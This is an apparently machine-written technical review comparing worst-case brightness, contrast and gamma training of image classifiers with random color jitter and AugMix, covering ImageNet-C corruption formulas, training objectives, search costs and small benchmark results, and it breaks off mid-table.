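# Worst-case brightness, contrast and gamma training compared with random color jitter and AugMix

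## Brightness, contrast and gamma changes, and the tests that use them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list. It learns from photographs that people have labelled. Its accuracy can fall on pictures that are brighter, darker or lower in contrast than the ones it learned from. Such differences are hard to avoid because natural images come from "different lighting conditions, with different cameras and different camera settings" (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*), and the processing after capture varies too. A common remedy is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the labelled photographs while keeping their labels.

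Random color jitter, AugMix and worst-case training are three ways to alter training images to help a classifier handle changes in lighting. Random color jitter draws brightness, contrast, saturation and sometimes hue settings at random for each image. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image and trains the model to make similar predictions on them. Worst-case training searches an allowed range for the setting that gives the classifier its highest loss on each image, then trains on the image altered that way. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

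Searching for the worst setting takes more computation because the network has to process each image more than once. The extra computation is worthwhile if it gives higher accuracy than jitter or AugMix on images with changed brightness, contrast or saturation, and on photographs taken in low light. No published study appears to compare all three methods on all of these tests with equal ranges and equal compute. The evidence comes from separate experiments in which "brightness" and "contrast" refer to different operations.

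### Five operations on one pixel

A color photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Here, each number ranges from 0, meaning no light in that channel, to 1, the most the file can hold. A photometric change applies the same rule to these values at every pixel and leaves objects where they were. Blur instead mixes neighbouring pixels, and noise gives each pixel its own random error. A photometric change's setting is the number or numbers that specify it.

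Take a grey pixel with the value 0.4 in all three channels. The simplest photometric change adds a constant b to every value:

x′ = clip(x + b)

A brightness shift of +0.2 takes a pixel from 0.4 to 0.6, and a shift of −0.2 takes it to 0.2. The clip operation replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, so a shift of +0.7 gives 1 instead of 1.1. After a shift of +0.2, clipping leaves every pixel that began at 0.8 or above at 1, so the detail in a bright sky disappears.

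The second operation multiplies by a factor a:

x′ = clip(a · x)

Multiplying a pixel value of 0.4 by a factor of 0.7 gives 0.28, and a factor of 1.3 gives 0.52. A factor of 3 would give 1.2, which is clipped to 1. Black stays black at any factor. The multiplication also shrinks or stretches the difference between any two pixels, so it changes brightness and contrast together, and different software libraries have used different names for it.

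Contrast in the stricter sense moves pixels toward or away from the average value of the image, m:

x′ = clip(m + c · (x − m))

If m is 0.5, a factor c of 0.4 moves the pixel from 0.4 to 0.46. A factor of 1.3 moves it away from the average, to 0.37, and a factor of 6 would move it to −0.1, which is clipped to 0. Unless pixels clip, the average brightness of the image does not change. Scaling about zero uses the same formula with m set to 0.

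A gamma change raises each value to a power:

x′ = x^γ

Powers above 1 darken the image, and powers below 1 brighten it. With γ = 0.6 the pixel goes from 0.4 to 0.58, and with γ = 1.4 it goes to 0.28. Nothing needs clipping, since 0 and 1 stay fixed and everything else stays between them. Scaling by 0.7 also took this pixel to 0.28, but the two operations change other pixels differently. Scaling takes a shadow pixel from 0.05 to 0.035 and a highlight from 0.9 to 0.63, while the gamma change takes them to 0.015 and 0.86. This gamma change therefore darkens shadows proportionally much more than highlights. The documentation of Kornia, an open-source image-processing library, recommends gamma over both the additive shift and the multiplication for adjusting intensity.

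Ding and colleagues used gamma powers from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images 32 pixels wide. They trained a new network at each power and tested it at the same power, so their experiment does not measure the effect of changing gamma after training.

Saturation, the strength of color, needs a colored pixel to show anything, because a grey one has no color to strengthen or weaken and stays at 0.4. Suppose the green channel is still 0.4 but red is 0.8 and blue is 0.2, which makes a brownish orange. One method converts the pixel to HSV, a description by hue, saturation and value. The value V is the largest of the three channels, here 0.8. The saturation S is the gap between the largest and the smallest channel divided by the largest, here 0.75. Multiplying S by a factor s, and clipping it at 1, moves the smaller channels relative to the largest:

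x′ = V − s · (V − x), as long as s · S does not exceed 1

With s = 0.7, green rises from 0.4 to 0.52. A different method, which PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* implements for one of the main neural-network libraries, blends the pixel with its grey version g, a weighted average of the three channels:

x′ = clip(s · x + (1 − s) · g)

Here g is about 0.50, and the same factor of 0.7 takes green only to 0.43. The gap between the two methods widens as s falls. At s = 0, the HSV method gives a pale grey of 0.8 and the blending method gives a middle grey of 0.50, so removing color in HSV also lightens the picture.

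### What ImageNet-C does to an image

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the most widely used test of this kind, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather (which includes brightness) and digital artefacts (which include contrast).

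The precise operations are in the code that they released with the benchmark. The machine-learning library YAMLE carries an adapted copy, with these settings for images at least 65 pixels wide:

| Severity | Brightness: added to V | Contrast: factor about each channel's mean | Saturate: new value of S | Grey 0.4 after brightness | Grey 0.4 after contrast, mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 · S | 0.5 | 0.46 |
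| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 · S | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 · S | 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 · S + 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 · S + 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.495 |

Every number in the brightness column is positive, so this corruption only brightens. For grey pixels, it is the plain additive shift. For colored pixels, it multiplies all three channels by the same factor, because it raises V while holding hue and saturation fixed. The green channel of the orange pixel rises from 0.4 to 0.45 at severity 1 and to 0.5 at severity 2. It stays at 0.5 for severities 3 to 5 because V has already reached its maximum of 1.

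The contrast factors are all below 1, so this corruption only lowers contrast, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that contrast "can be high or low depending on lighting conditions". At severity 5, black and white end up only 0.05 apart on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, before the light JPEG compression that the stored images also undergo.

Saturate's first two severities remove most of the color, and its last three add color. At severity 5, any pixel whose saturation S was 0.04 or more becomes fully saturated. Saturate is the digital one of four extra corruptions, one per family, that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied so that researchers could choose between models without consulting the 15 in the main benchmark. The other three are speckle noise, Gaussian blur and spatter. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue also lists 15 corruptions plus these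 four.

The headline score leaves saturate out. For each of the 15 types, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a much older network:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results, in percent, and lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 trained only on unaltered images scored 76.7 overall, 57 on brightness and 71 on contrast. Brightness was its best result of the 15, which leaves less room for improvement there than on glass blur, for example, where it scored 89. Since each type has a weight of one fifteenth, a method that cut the brightness figure by 15 points and changed nothing else would lower the mean by only one point. A comparison of photometric training methods therefore needs the separate brightness and contrast figures, and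 it can cover saturation only where researchers reported the extra set.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C test corruptions, and they ask researchers who do so to state it, because fitting the corruptions directly makes a model look more robust than it is. Color jitter and worst-case brightness training both come close to doing this, since they train on changes similar to those in the test. A good brightness score after such training is evidence of robustness to brightness changes, but weak evidence of robustness in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich also distinguish average-case robustness, which ImageNet-C measures, from worst-case robustness. ImageNet-C tests every classifier on the same corrupted images, whereas worst-case training prepares a classifier for changes chosen to exploit its particular weaknesses.

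Versions for smaller images use milder settings. In YAMLE's code, images of 32 pixels or less get brightness additions from 0.05 to 0.3 and contrast factors from 0.75 down to 0.15. The same severity number therefore means a weaker change on CIFAR-10-C, which uses small images, than on ImageNet-C.

None of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C uniformly darkens the image or changes its gamma. The noise corruptions come closest to low light, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in dim conditions. Their shot noise imitates the randomness of light arriving in discrete packets. The code draws a random count for each pixel, averaging 60 for pure white at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5, then divides every count by that white-pixel average to restore the original brightness. The result has the grain of a dim scene at the exposure of a well-lit one. A classifier could handle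 that grain well and still fail on a dark photograph, so ImageNet-C scores are at best indirect evidence about low light, and testing it directly requires real dark photographs.

### The ranges that training uses

Random jitter has no standard strength. In PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, the user sets a number b, and the routine draws a brightness factor uniformly between 1 − b and 1 + b, with a minimum of 0. Contrast and saturation work the same way, and the changes are applied in random order. The default for each is 0, which changes nothing, so a paper that uses color jitter needs to report its settings for readers to know how strong the jitter was. The R routine *icevision_ColorJitter* has a default of 0.2 for each property, so its factors range from 0.8 to 1.2. PyTorch's library has a gamma function, but *ColorJitter* has no gamma option.

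PyTorch's brightness adjustment multiplies pixel values by a factor. Its contrast adjustment is the stricter kind, which scales values about an average, but it uses the average of the grey version of the image for all three channels, while ImageNet-C uses a separate average for each channel. As the factor falls toward 0, a strongly tinted picture therefore fades to its average color in the ImageNet-C version and to plain grey in the PyTorch version.

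*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses the labels "brightness" and "contrast" in yet another way. Its adversary is a program that picks a setting for each image to raise the classifier's loss, following the loss gradient, the direction in which a small change of setting raises the loss. The brightness change adds a constant between −0.2 and +0.2 to every channel. The "contrast" change scales every channel about zero by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so it is the same operation as PyTorch's brightness and differs from ImageNet-C's contrast. Kornia uses the same names, taken from a computer-vision textbook by Richard Szeliski, and its documentation warns that other frameworks follow other conventions.

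| Operation | ImageNet-C | Random jitter at strength 0.2, PyTorch formulas | Adversary of Hsiung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | +0.1 to +0.5, to V ("brightness") | none | −0.2 to +0.2, to each channel ("brightness") |
| Scaling about zero | none | 0.8 to 1.2 ("brightness") | 0.7 to 1.3 ("contrast") |
| Contrast about the mean | 0.4 down to 0.05, each channel's mean | 0.8 to 1.2, mean of the grey version | none as a single step |
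| Saturation | factors 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5 and 20 in HSV, the last two with a constant added | 0.8 to 1.2, blending with grey | 0.7 to 1.3, in HSV |
| Gamma | none | none | none |

The adversary can approximate a true contrast change by combining its two moves. For an image with a mean of 0.5, multiplying by 0.7 and then adding 0.15 is exactly a contrast factor of 0.7. ImageNet-C's mildest contrast change is much stronger, with a factor of 0.4. All five contrast severities and all five saturate severities lie outside both training ranges in the table, so a classifier trained on either range has to extrapolate to do well on them. The brightness severities overlap more with the training ranges. On grey pixels, severities 1 and 2 fall within the adversary's shift of ±0.2, while jitter's largest brightness factor raises 0.4 only to 0.48, just short of severity 1.

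The two training ranges differ widely toward the dark end. Jitter's brightness factor can lower the grey pixel from 0.4 to 0.32 at most, while the adversary can multiply it by 0.7 and then subtract 0.2, which leaves 0.08. An experiment that compared worst-case training on the adversary's range with jitter at strength 0.2 would change both the range and the way of choosing a setting, so better results from worst-case training could come from the wider range alone.

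## What searching for the worst setting changes in training

When worst-case training and random jitter use the same range of settings, they differ only in how often the network trains on each one. Jitter gives every setting an equal chance, while worst-case training picks the setting with the highest loss. Unlike both, AugMix also changes what the loss measures.

### Three quantities to minimize

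Let x be a training image with label y, S the allowed range of settings, and T_s(x) the image after a photometric change with setting s. The network f turns an image into a list of probabilities, one per class, and ℓ is the loss on that list. Training adjusts the network's weights to make one of these quantities small:

| Method | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|
| Random color jitter | mean over images of [ mean over s in S of ℓ(f(T_s(x)), y) ] |
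| Worst-case training | mean over images of [ maximum over s in S of ℓ(f(T_s(x)), y) ] |
| AugMix | mean over images of [ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · JS(f(x); f(x₁); f(x₂)) ] |

Jitter and worst-case training differ only in that jitter takes a mean where worst-case training takes a maximum. In the AugMix row, x₁ and x₂ are blended copies of the image. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which grows as the predictions for the image and its two copies move apart, and λ sets its weight. The label y is used only with the unaltered image, so the altered copies affect training only through the JS term.

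Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, used the worst-case form for natural changes such as brightness, contrast and snow. Their T can be a fixed formula or a learned variation model, a generative network that changes one condition in a given image. Pixel-norm adversarial training minimizes a similar maximum, but it adds a separate small number to every value in the image. A color image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, so searching for the worst case at random is hopeless. Random search is practical for brightness, contrast and gamma because they have only three settings in total.

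### How AugMix builds its loss

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, gave the procedure in full. For each training image it runs as follows:

1. Draw three mixing weights at random that add up to 1.
2. For each weight, build a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image or posterizing it (cutting the number of tonal levels). Operations that have a strength get a random one.
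3. Apply each chain to the original image, multiply the result by its weight, and add the three results.
4. Draw a number m between 0 and 1, and blend m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of the mixture.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a second blended copy.
6. Run the original and both copies through the network and compute the loss.

Suppose the three chains turn a grey pixel of 0.4 into 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture is 0.36, and blending it with the original pixel at m = 0.5 gives 0.38. Blending keeps the result close to the original even when one chain distorts the image badly. Hendrycks and colleagues chose blending because long chains of operations alone can leave an image unrecognizable.

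The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average distance of the three predictions from their mean, M. Each distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p · ln(p / M), where p is the predicted probability. With two classes, suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. M is then 0.7 for the correct class and 0.3 for the other, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.19. AugMix sets λ to 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which reuses the loss for other network designs. The disagreement therefore adds 2.3 to the loss, while classifying the original adds 0.1. If the network had made the same wrong prediction for all three versions, the divergence would have been zero, and only the classification term would have corrected it.

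Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave an error rate of 26.9%, and random chains alone lowered it to 17.0%. Adding the consistency term to the chains lowered it to 14.7%, adding blending instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both lowered it to 11.2%. If an experiment finds AugMix ahead of or behind worst-case training, the difference could therefore come from the blending, the consistency term or the choice of settings.

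Hendrycks and colleagues also removed brightness, contrast, color and sharpness from the list of operations, along with one that covers part of the image, because they overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. A network trained with AugMix can still become robust to brightness changes, but it has to learn this from other kinds of changes, while jitter and photometric worst-case training vary brightness directly.

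Training can also combine consistency with search. Hsiung and colleagues describe a version of their worst-case training that searches for the setting at which the prediction differs most from the prediction on the unaltered image. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations and consistency term but searches for the mixing weights that give the highest loss.

### Searching with random draws or with gradients

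Finding the maximum loss over a range would require testing every setting in it, so practical methods approximate it. Their computing time depends on how many forward and backward passes they use. A forward pass computes the network's prediction for an image, and a backward pass computes how a small change in each weight, or in the setting, would change the loss.

Worst-of-k draws k random settings for an image, runs the k altered copies through the network, and trains on the copy with the highest loss, so only that copy needs a backward pass. With k = 1 it is random jitter, and as k grows it approaches a complete search of the range. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used it with k = 10 for rotations and shifts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

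Gradient search starts from one setting and moves it toward higher loss. Hsiung and colleagues begin at a random point and repeat this update:

new s = clip(s + step · sign(slope of the loss at s))

The clip operation keeps s inside the allowed range. Training takes seven steps for each kind of change, with a step size of 2.5 times the width of the range, divided by 14. For the brightness range of −0.2 to +0.2, that is about 0.07. If the search starts at +0.05 and the loss rises with brightness, it moves to 0.12 and then 0.19, reaches the limit of 0.2, and stays there for the remaining steps. If the loss is lowest at 0 and highest at −0.2, the same start still leads to +0.2 and misses the highest loss. Restarting from several random points reduces this risk but multiplies the computation.

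The table counts the passes for one training image, and its last column treats a forward and a backward pass as equally expensive.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random jitter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AugMix | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Gradient search, 7 steps each for brightness and contrast | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Grid of 10 brightness by 10 contrast settings | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

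Engstrom and colleagues report that worst-of-10 training took roughly six times as long as standard training, close to the count of 5.5. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) applies worst-of-k to several existing augmentation methods and describes the extra computation as insignificant. Its ImageNet experiments used four copies per image, which by the same count takes 2.5 times the computation of a single copy. The paper is right that this is less computation than training on all four copies, which takes four backward passes. A comparison at equal compute would let jitter train for several times as many steps as worst-of-k, or on several copies of each image at once.

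Hsiung and colleagues argue for gradient search over a grid because the grid grows exponentially, with K^N combinations for K values of each of N settings. Gradient search with ten steps and five restarts needs 50 · N steps. For the five kinds of change in their comparison, a grid with ten values each would have 100,000 combinations, while gradient search would need 250 steps. For brightness and contrast alone, both counts are 100, and each gradient step takes more computation than testing a grid combination because it includes a backward pass. Their argument is therefore weak for the one to three settings of a photometric change.

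### An example with five settings

Suppose a range contains five equally likely settings, and the network's losses on one image at those settings are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The average loss for a random setting is 0.70, and the maximum is 1.6. Worst-of-2 draws two settings independently and uses the larger loss. Of the 25 possible ordered pairs, the larger loss is 1.6 in nine, 0.9 in seven, 0.5 in five, 0.3 in three and 0.2 in one, so the expected loss is 0.972.

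| Method | Expected loss | Share of training at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.5 | at 0.9 | at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random jitter | 0.70 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Worst-of-2 | 0.972 | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Worst-of-10 | 1.52 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% | 89% |
| True maximum | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Ten draws include the worst setting 89% of the time, because the chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or 11%. A more thorough search could raise the expected loss only from 1.52 to 1.6. Random jitter also applies the worst setting to each image about 18 times over 90 passes through the training set. With so few settings, a search mainly changes how much weight the worst one gets in training.

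In a continuous range, coverage depends on the number of settings and the size of the harmful region. If the highest losses lie in one fifth of a brightness range, at least one of ten draws lands there 89% of the time, as in the example. The chance falls to 34% if the highest losses occur only where brightness and contrast are each in a particular fifth, and to 8% if gamma must be as well. Ten draws therefore cover a range better when one setting accounts for most of the harm than when the harm requires a combination of settings.

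Worst-of-k also becomes a much weaker search if the program picks the worst draw for a whole batch, the group of images that the network processes together, instead of for each image. In the pseudocode that Robey and colleagues published for their version, each round draws a setting for every image in the batch, and the program keeps the round with the highest total loss. High and low losses largely cancel within a batch. With 64 images that all have the five losses above, the highest-loss round of ten would have an average loss of about 0.80, close to jitter's 0.70 and far from the 1.52 that a choice per image gives. Robey and colleagues found that methods based on random draws generally did better than gradient search, but a result for the procedure as written applies only to this weaker search.

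### Why the hardest settings may deserve more weight

The argument for searching is strongest when failures are rare. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) tested classifiers of handwritten digits on chains of three changes. The changes came from 211 options, including brightness, contrast and color at various strengths, which gives about 9.4 million possible chains. One classifier, with 99.3% accuracy on unaltered digits, withstood a large share of 10,000 random chains but failed badly on a few. The worst of the 10,000 lowered accuracy to 16% on average across six classifiers. An evolutionary search, which recombines and alters the most harmful chains found so far, lowered it to 12%, taking the most harmful result from six runs of 1,000 tests on each classifier. Random jitter over the same chains would produce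 the worst cases less than once in a thousand draws.

Volpi and Murino looked for one chain of changes that hurts performance across the whole dataset, whereas worst-of-k and gradient search pick a setting for each image. They also searched a much larger range than one of brightness and contrast settings. Their result supports searching long chains more than searching for a single brightness setting.

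If the true maximum loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half at every setting, so the classifier is right throughout the range. An average loss of 0.70 does not guarantee this. In the example, that average includes a setting with a loss of 1.6, where the correct class has a probability of only 0.20. The maximum is also an upper limit on the average loss under any mixture of settings from the range, which is useful when nobody knows how dark or bright future photographs will be. These guarantees apply only to the images and range in question, and only if the search has found the true maximum, which ten random draws cannot establish.

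Gong and colleagues give a more general reason why taking the maximum loss over random copies may help. Near the unaltered image, the loss at a small setting s is roughly the original loss plus g · s, where g is the slope. Jitter with an average setting of zero draws positive and negative values equally often, so the slope term averages to zero. If training instead uses the largest loss from several draws, and the settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the slope term adds an average of 0.56 · σ · |g| with two draws and 1.54 · σ · |g| with ten. Worst-of-k therefore penalizes a steep loss and favors networks whose predictions change slowly with the setting.

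Gong and colleagues proved that, for small Gaussian noise on the whole input, training on the worst of k random draws adds a penalty proportional to the length of the loss gradient and to the square root of log k. The same first-order expansion of the loss gives a version for a single setting, such as brightness. This version assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the setting's range, and a brightness range of ±0.2 may be too wide for that. Because the penalty grows slowly with k, the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first few draws.

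### How the hardest settings can mislead

If the loss rises steadily as an image gets darker or brighter, the worst setting is always one of the two ends of the range. The network then trains mostly on brightness changes of −0.2 and +0.2. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) searched over rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and observed that the most harmful settings usually lay near the extremes. Brightness may well behave the same way, in which case an elaborate search is wasteful. Testing both ends of a brightness range takes two forward passes, and testing the four corners of a brightness and contrast range takes four.

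Wang and colleagues describe a similar loss of variety in pixel-norm adversarial training. They plotted a network's internal features for 300 training images from each of three CIFAR-10 classes. The adversarial copies collapsed into a small region near the boundaries between classes. AugMix copies spread widely around each class, but few came near a boundary. This motivated AugMax, which picks the operations at random to keep variety and searches only over how they are blended. On ImageNet, AugMax took about 1.5 times as long to train as AugMix. The adversarial copies in the plots had thousands of independently altered values, so the plots are only loosely informative about a search over a single brightness setting.

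A wide range creates a worse problem, because an extreme setting can erase the object. At a contrast factor of 0, every image becomes a single flat color, its average. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are equally common and this color is unrelated to the class, no network can get the average loss on such images below ln 1000, about 6.9. Worst-case training over a range that includes this setting will nearly always select it, so the network learns almost nothing from the versions where the object is visible. With random jitter that chooses evenly among five settings, one of them blank, four fifths of the training images would still be usable.

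Neither picking the setting with the maximum loss nor following the gradient reveals when an image has become unreadable. Volpi and Murino acknowledge that their search does not itself require the content to be preserved, and they rely on choosing suitable operations and strengths beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when its colors are altered. The label is then wrong, and a search for high loss will favor such cases. Search therefore needs a more carefully chosen range than jitter does, and a range that suits jitter may be too wide. Comparing the methods on one shared range isolates the effect of how settings are chosen, but it may put one of the methods at a disadvantage.

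ImageNet-C also measures a different quantity from the one that worst-case training minimizes. Its score adds up errors over five fixed severities. A second network with a loss of 0.9 at all five settings would have a lower maximum loss than the network in the example (0.9 against 1.6) but a higher average (0.90 against 0.70). It would be better by the worst-case training objective but would rank lower on a test that averages the loss over the five settings. The two goals need not conflict, since training on hard settings can also improve results on easier ones, but a lower maximum does not guarantee a better ImageNet-C score.

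Accuracy on unaltered images can also fall. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pixel-norm adversarial training raised the average error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 17.3%, while with AugMix it was 5.1%. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives this drop in accuracy as a reason to compromise and let the model fail on a small proportion of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same work, calls ordinary adversarial training overly conservative. In the example, leaving out the worst fifth of the settings lowers the quantity to minimize from 1.6 to 0.9, and one unreadable setting can no longer dominate training. A simpler protection is to mix in unaltered images, as both Robey and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do.

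### Rotations and shifts as a parallel case

Rotating and shifting an image involves three settings: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Engstrom and colleagues allowed angles up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They trained one ImageNet network in the standard way, one on random rotations and shifts, and one on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, on randomly altered ones, and on the worst of 775 combinations of settings for each image.

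| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Worst-of-10 training gained 20 points over random training against the adversary. It also gained 4.6 points on random changes, which are what random training uses, and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. This is the best evidence here that training on the worst case can improve average accuracy. However, the worst-of-10 network used about six times as much computation in training, which may explain some of the gain. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the gain on random changes was only 1.4 points, from 90.9% to 92.4%.

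With worst-of-10 training, widening the training range to 40 degrees and about 13% raised accuracy against the adversary from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet.

Gradient search did poorly in these experiments. Against the standard ImageNet network, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, while ten random draws reduced it to 47.8%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift distance and found many small peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid search finds more harmful rotations and shifts than gradient search does. It also reports that a much finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

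In Barbany Mayor's experiments on handwritten digits, ten random draws missed many more failures with six settings than with three. With three settings, a network trained on the worst of ten draws had 96.8% accuracy against ten random draws and 87.2% against the full grid. With six settings, which added changes of scale and a slant, the same training gave 75.9% against ten draws and 39.6% against a hundred. Barbany Mayor also tried a search that remembers the worst combination found for each image and starts from there the next time. With three settings and five times as many passes as worst-of-10, this search raised accuracy against the grid from 87.2% to 90.1%.

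Brightness and contrast may be easier to search than rotation. A rotation moves edges across the pixel grid and pushes parts of the image out of the frame, while a brightness change leaves every edge in place. But Hsiung and colleagues describe the loss over their color changes and rotations as highly complex, with more than one peak, so experiments are needed to show how well gradient search works on photometric changes.

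### Canceling brightness and contrast without any search

Brightness and contrast have another property that rotation lacks: a simple calculation can undo them without knowing the setting. Take one color channel of one image, with mean m and standard deviation d, and standardize every pixel:

z = (x − m) / d

An affine change is one that multiplies every value by a positive number a and adds a number b. It turns x into a · x + b, the mean into a · m + b, and the standard deviation into a · d. The standardized pixel becomes

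z′ = (a · x + b − a · m − b) / (a · d) = (x − m) / d = z

z does not depend on a or b. Before clipping and rounding, this holds for the additive brightness shift, scaling about zero, and contrast changes about any fixed average, including the ImageNet-C and PyTorch versions. A network that receives only z has the same loss at every such setting, so the average loss over random settings equals the maximum, and a search cannot find a worse setting.

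A gamma change does not cancel. Take a channel with four pixels:

| Version | Pixel values | Standardized values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Multiplied by 0.7, plus 0.1 | 0.24, 0.38, 0.52, 0.66 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Gamma of 2 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | −1.14, −0.62, 0.26, 1.50 |

Gamma changes the relative distances between tones, and no single a and b can restore them. Saturation does not cancel either, because its effect on one channel depends on the other two. The ImageNet-C brightness corruption cancels on a grey image but not on a colored one, where it scales pixels by different factors. Gamma and saturation are therefore better tests of what worst-case training adds than affine brightness or contrast changes, which a network can be designed to cancel.

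Most ImageNet classifiers subtract a fixed mean and divide by a fixed standard deviation for the whole dataset, which leaves a brightness shift in place. Some networks also use instance normalization, which standardizes each channel of a layer's output separately for every image. Wang and colleagues use it for half the channels in their AugMax networks and cite earlier work in which it made features less sensitive to color and style. Without their new normalization layers, AugMax improved only marginally on AugMix. A good brightness or contrast score for the full method could therefore come from the normalization as much as from the search.

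Clipping and rounding limit what standardization can recover. No later calculation can separate values that clipping has made equal. Rounding to 8 bits also merges values. At a contrast factor of 0.05, it leaves only about 13 levels from black to white. These levels are about 0.08 apart on the original scale, so two tones that differed by 0.03 may become identical. Standardization spreads the levels apart again without separating the merged tones, and it amplifies any noise that entered after the contrast fell. Training on low-contrast images could still help a network recognize objects from so few levels.

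## Head-to-head trials on small image sets

If searching for the worst-case value of a single brightness setting mostly changes how often training uses the extremes, it should improve little on random draws from the same range. Small trials can test this because it is practical to train dozens of networks that differ only in how the setting was chosen during training. Most of the trials below use images 32 pixels wide, and many use a network with only two convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image.

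### Dark house numbers to bright ones

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) ran the closest comparison of random brightness, AugMix and worst-case training in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*. They used SVHN, a set of color photographs of digits from house numbers. For each method, they trained five networks from different random seeds on dark images, then tested them on dark, medium and bright ones. They made these images with PyTorch's brightness adjustment, which multiplies pixel values by a factor.

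Some methods adjust brightness with PyTorch, and others use a learned variation model, the generative network that Robey and colleagues trained to change brightness. In the table, the figure after ± is the spread across the five networks.

| Training | Bright images | Medium | Dark | Calibration error, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.3 ± 4.3 | 67.4 ± 4.2 | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 47.8 ± 6.8 |
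| Pixel-norm adversarial | 50.7 ± 7.5 | 75.6 ± 4.3 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 36.2 ± 12.8 |
| Random brightness | 77.7 ± 2.5 | 86.6 ± 1.0 | 87.3 ± 2.1 | 19.0 ± 1.5 |
| AugMix | 82.6 ± 1.8 | 86.9 ± 0.4 | 88.9 ± 0.6 | 7.8 ± 1.8 |
| AugMix with worst-of-k | 82.7 ± 0.7 | 86.5 ± 0.5 | 88.9 ± 0.4 | 5.8 ± 1.4 |
| Learned model, random draws | 78.4 ± 2.1 | 84.8 ± 0.5 | 83.9 ± 3.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Learned model, worst-of-k | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 85.2 ± 1.0 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 7.0 ± 0.9 |
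| Learned model, gradient search | 80.3 ± 0.2 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 0.7 |

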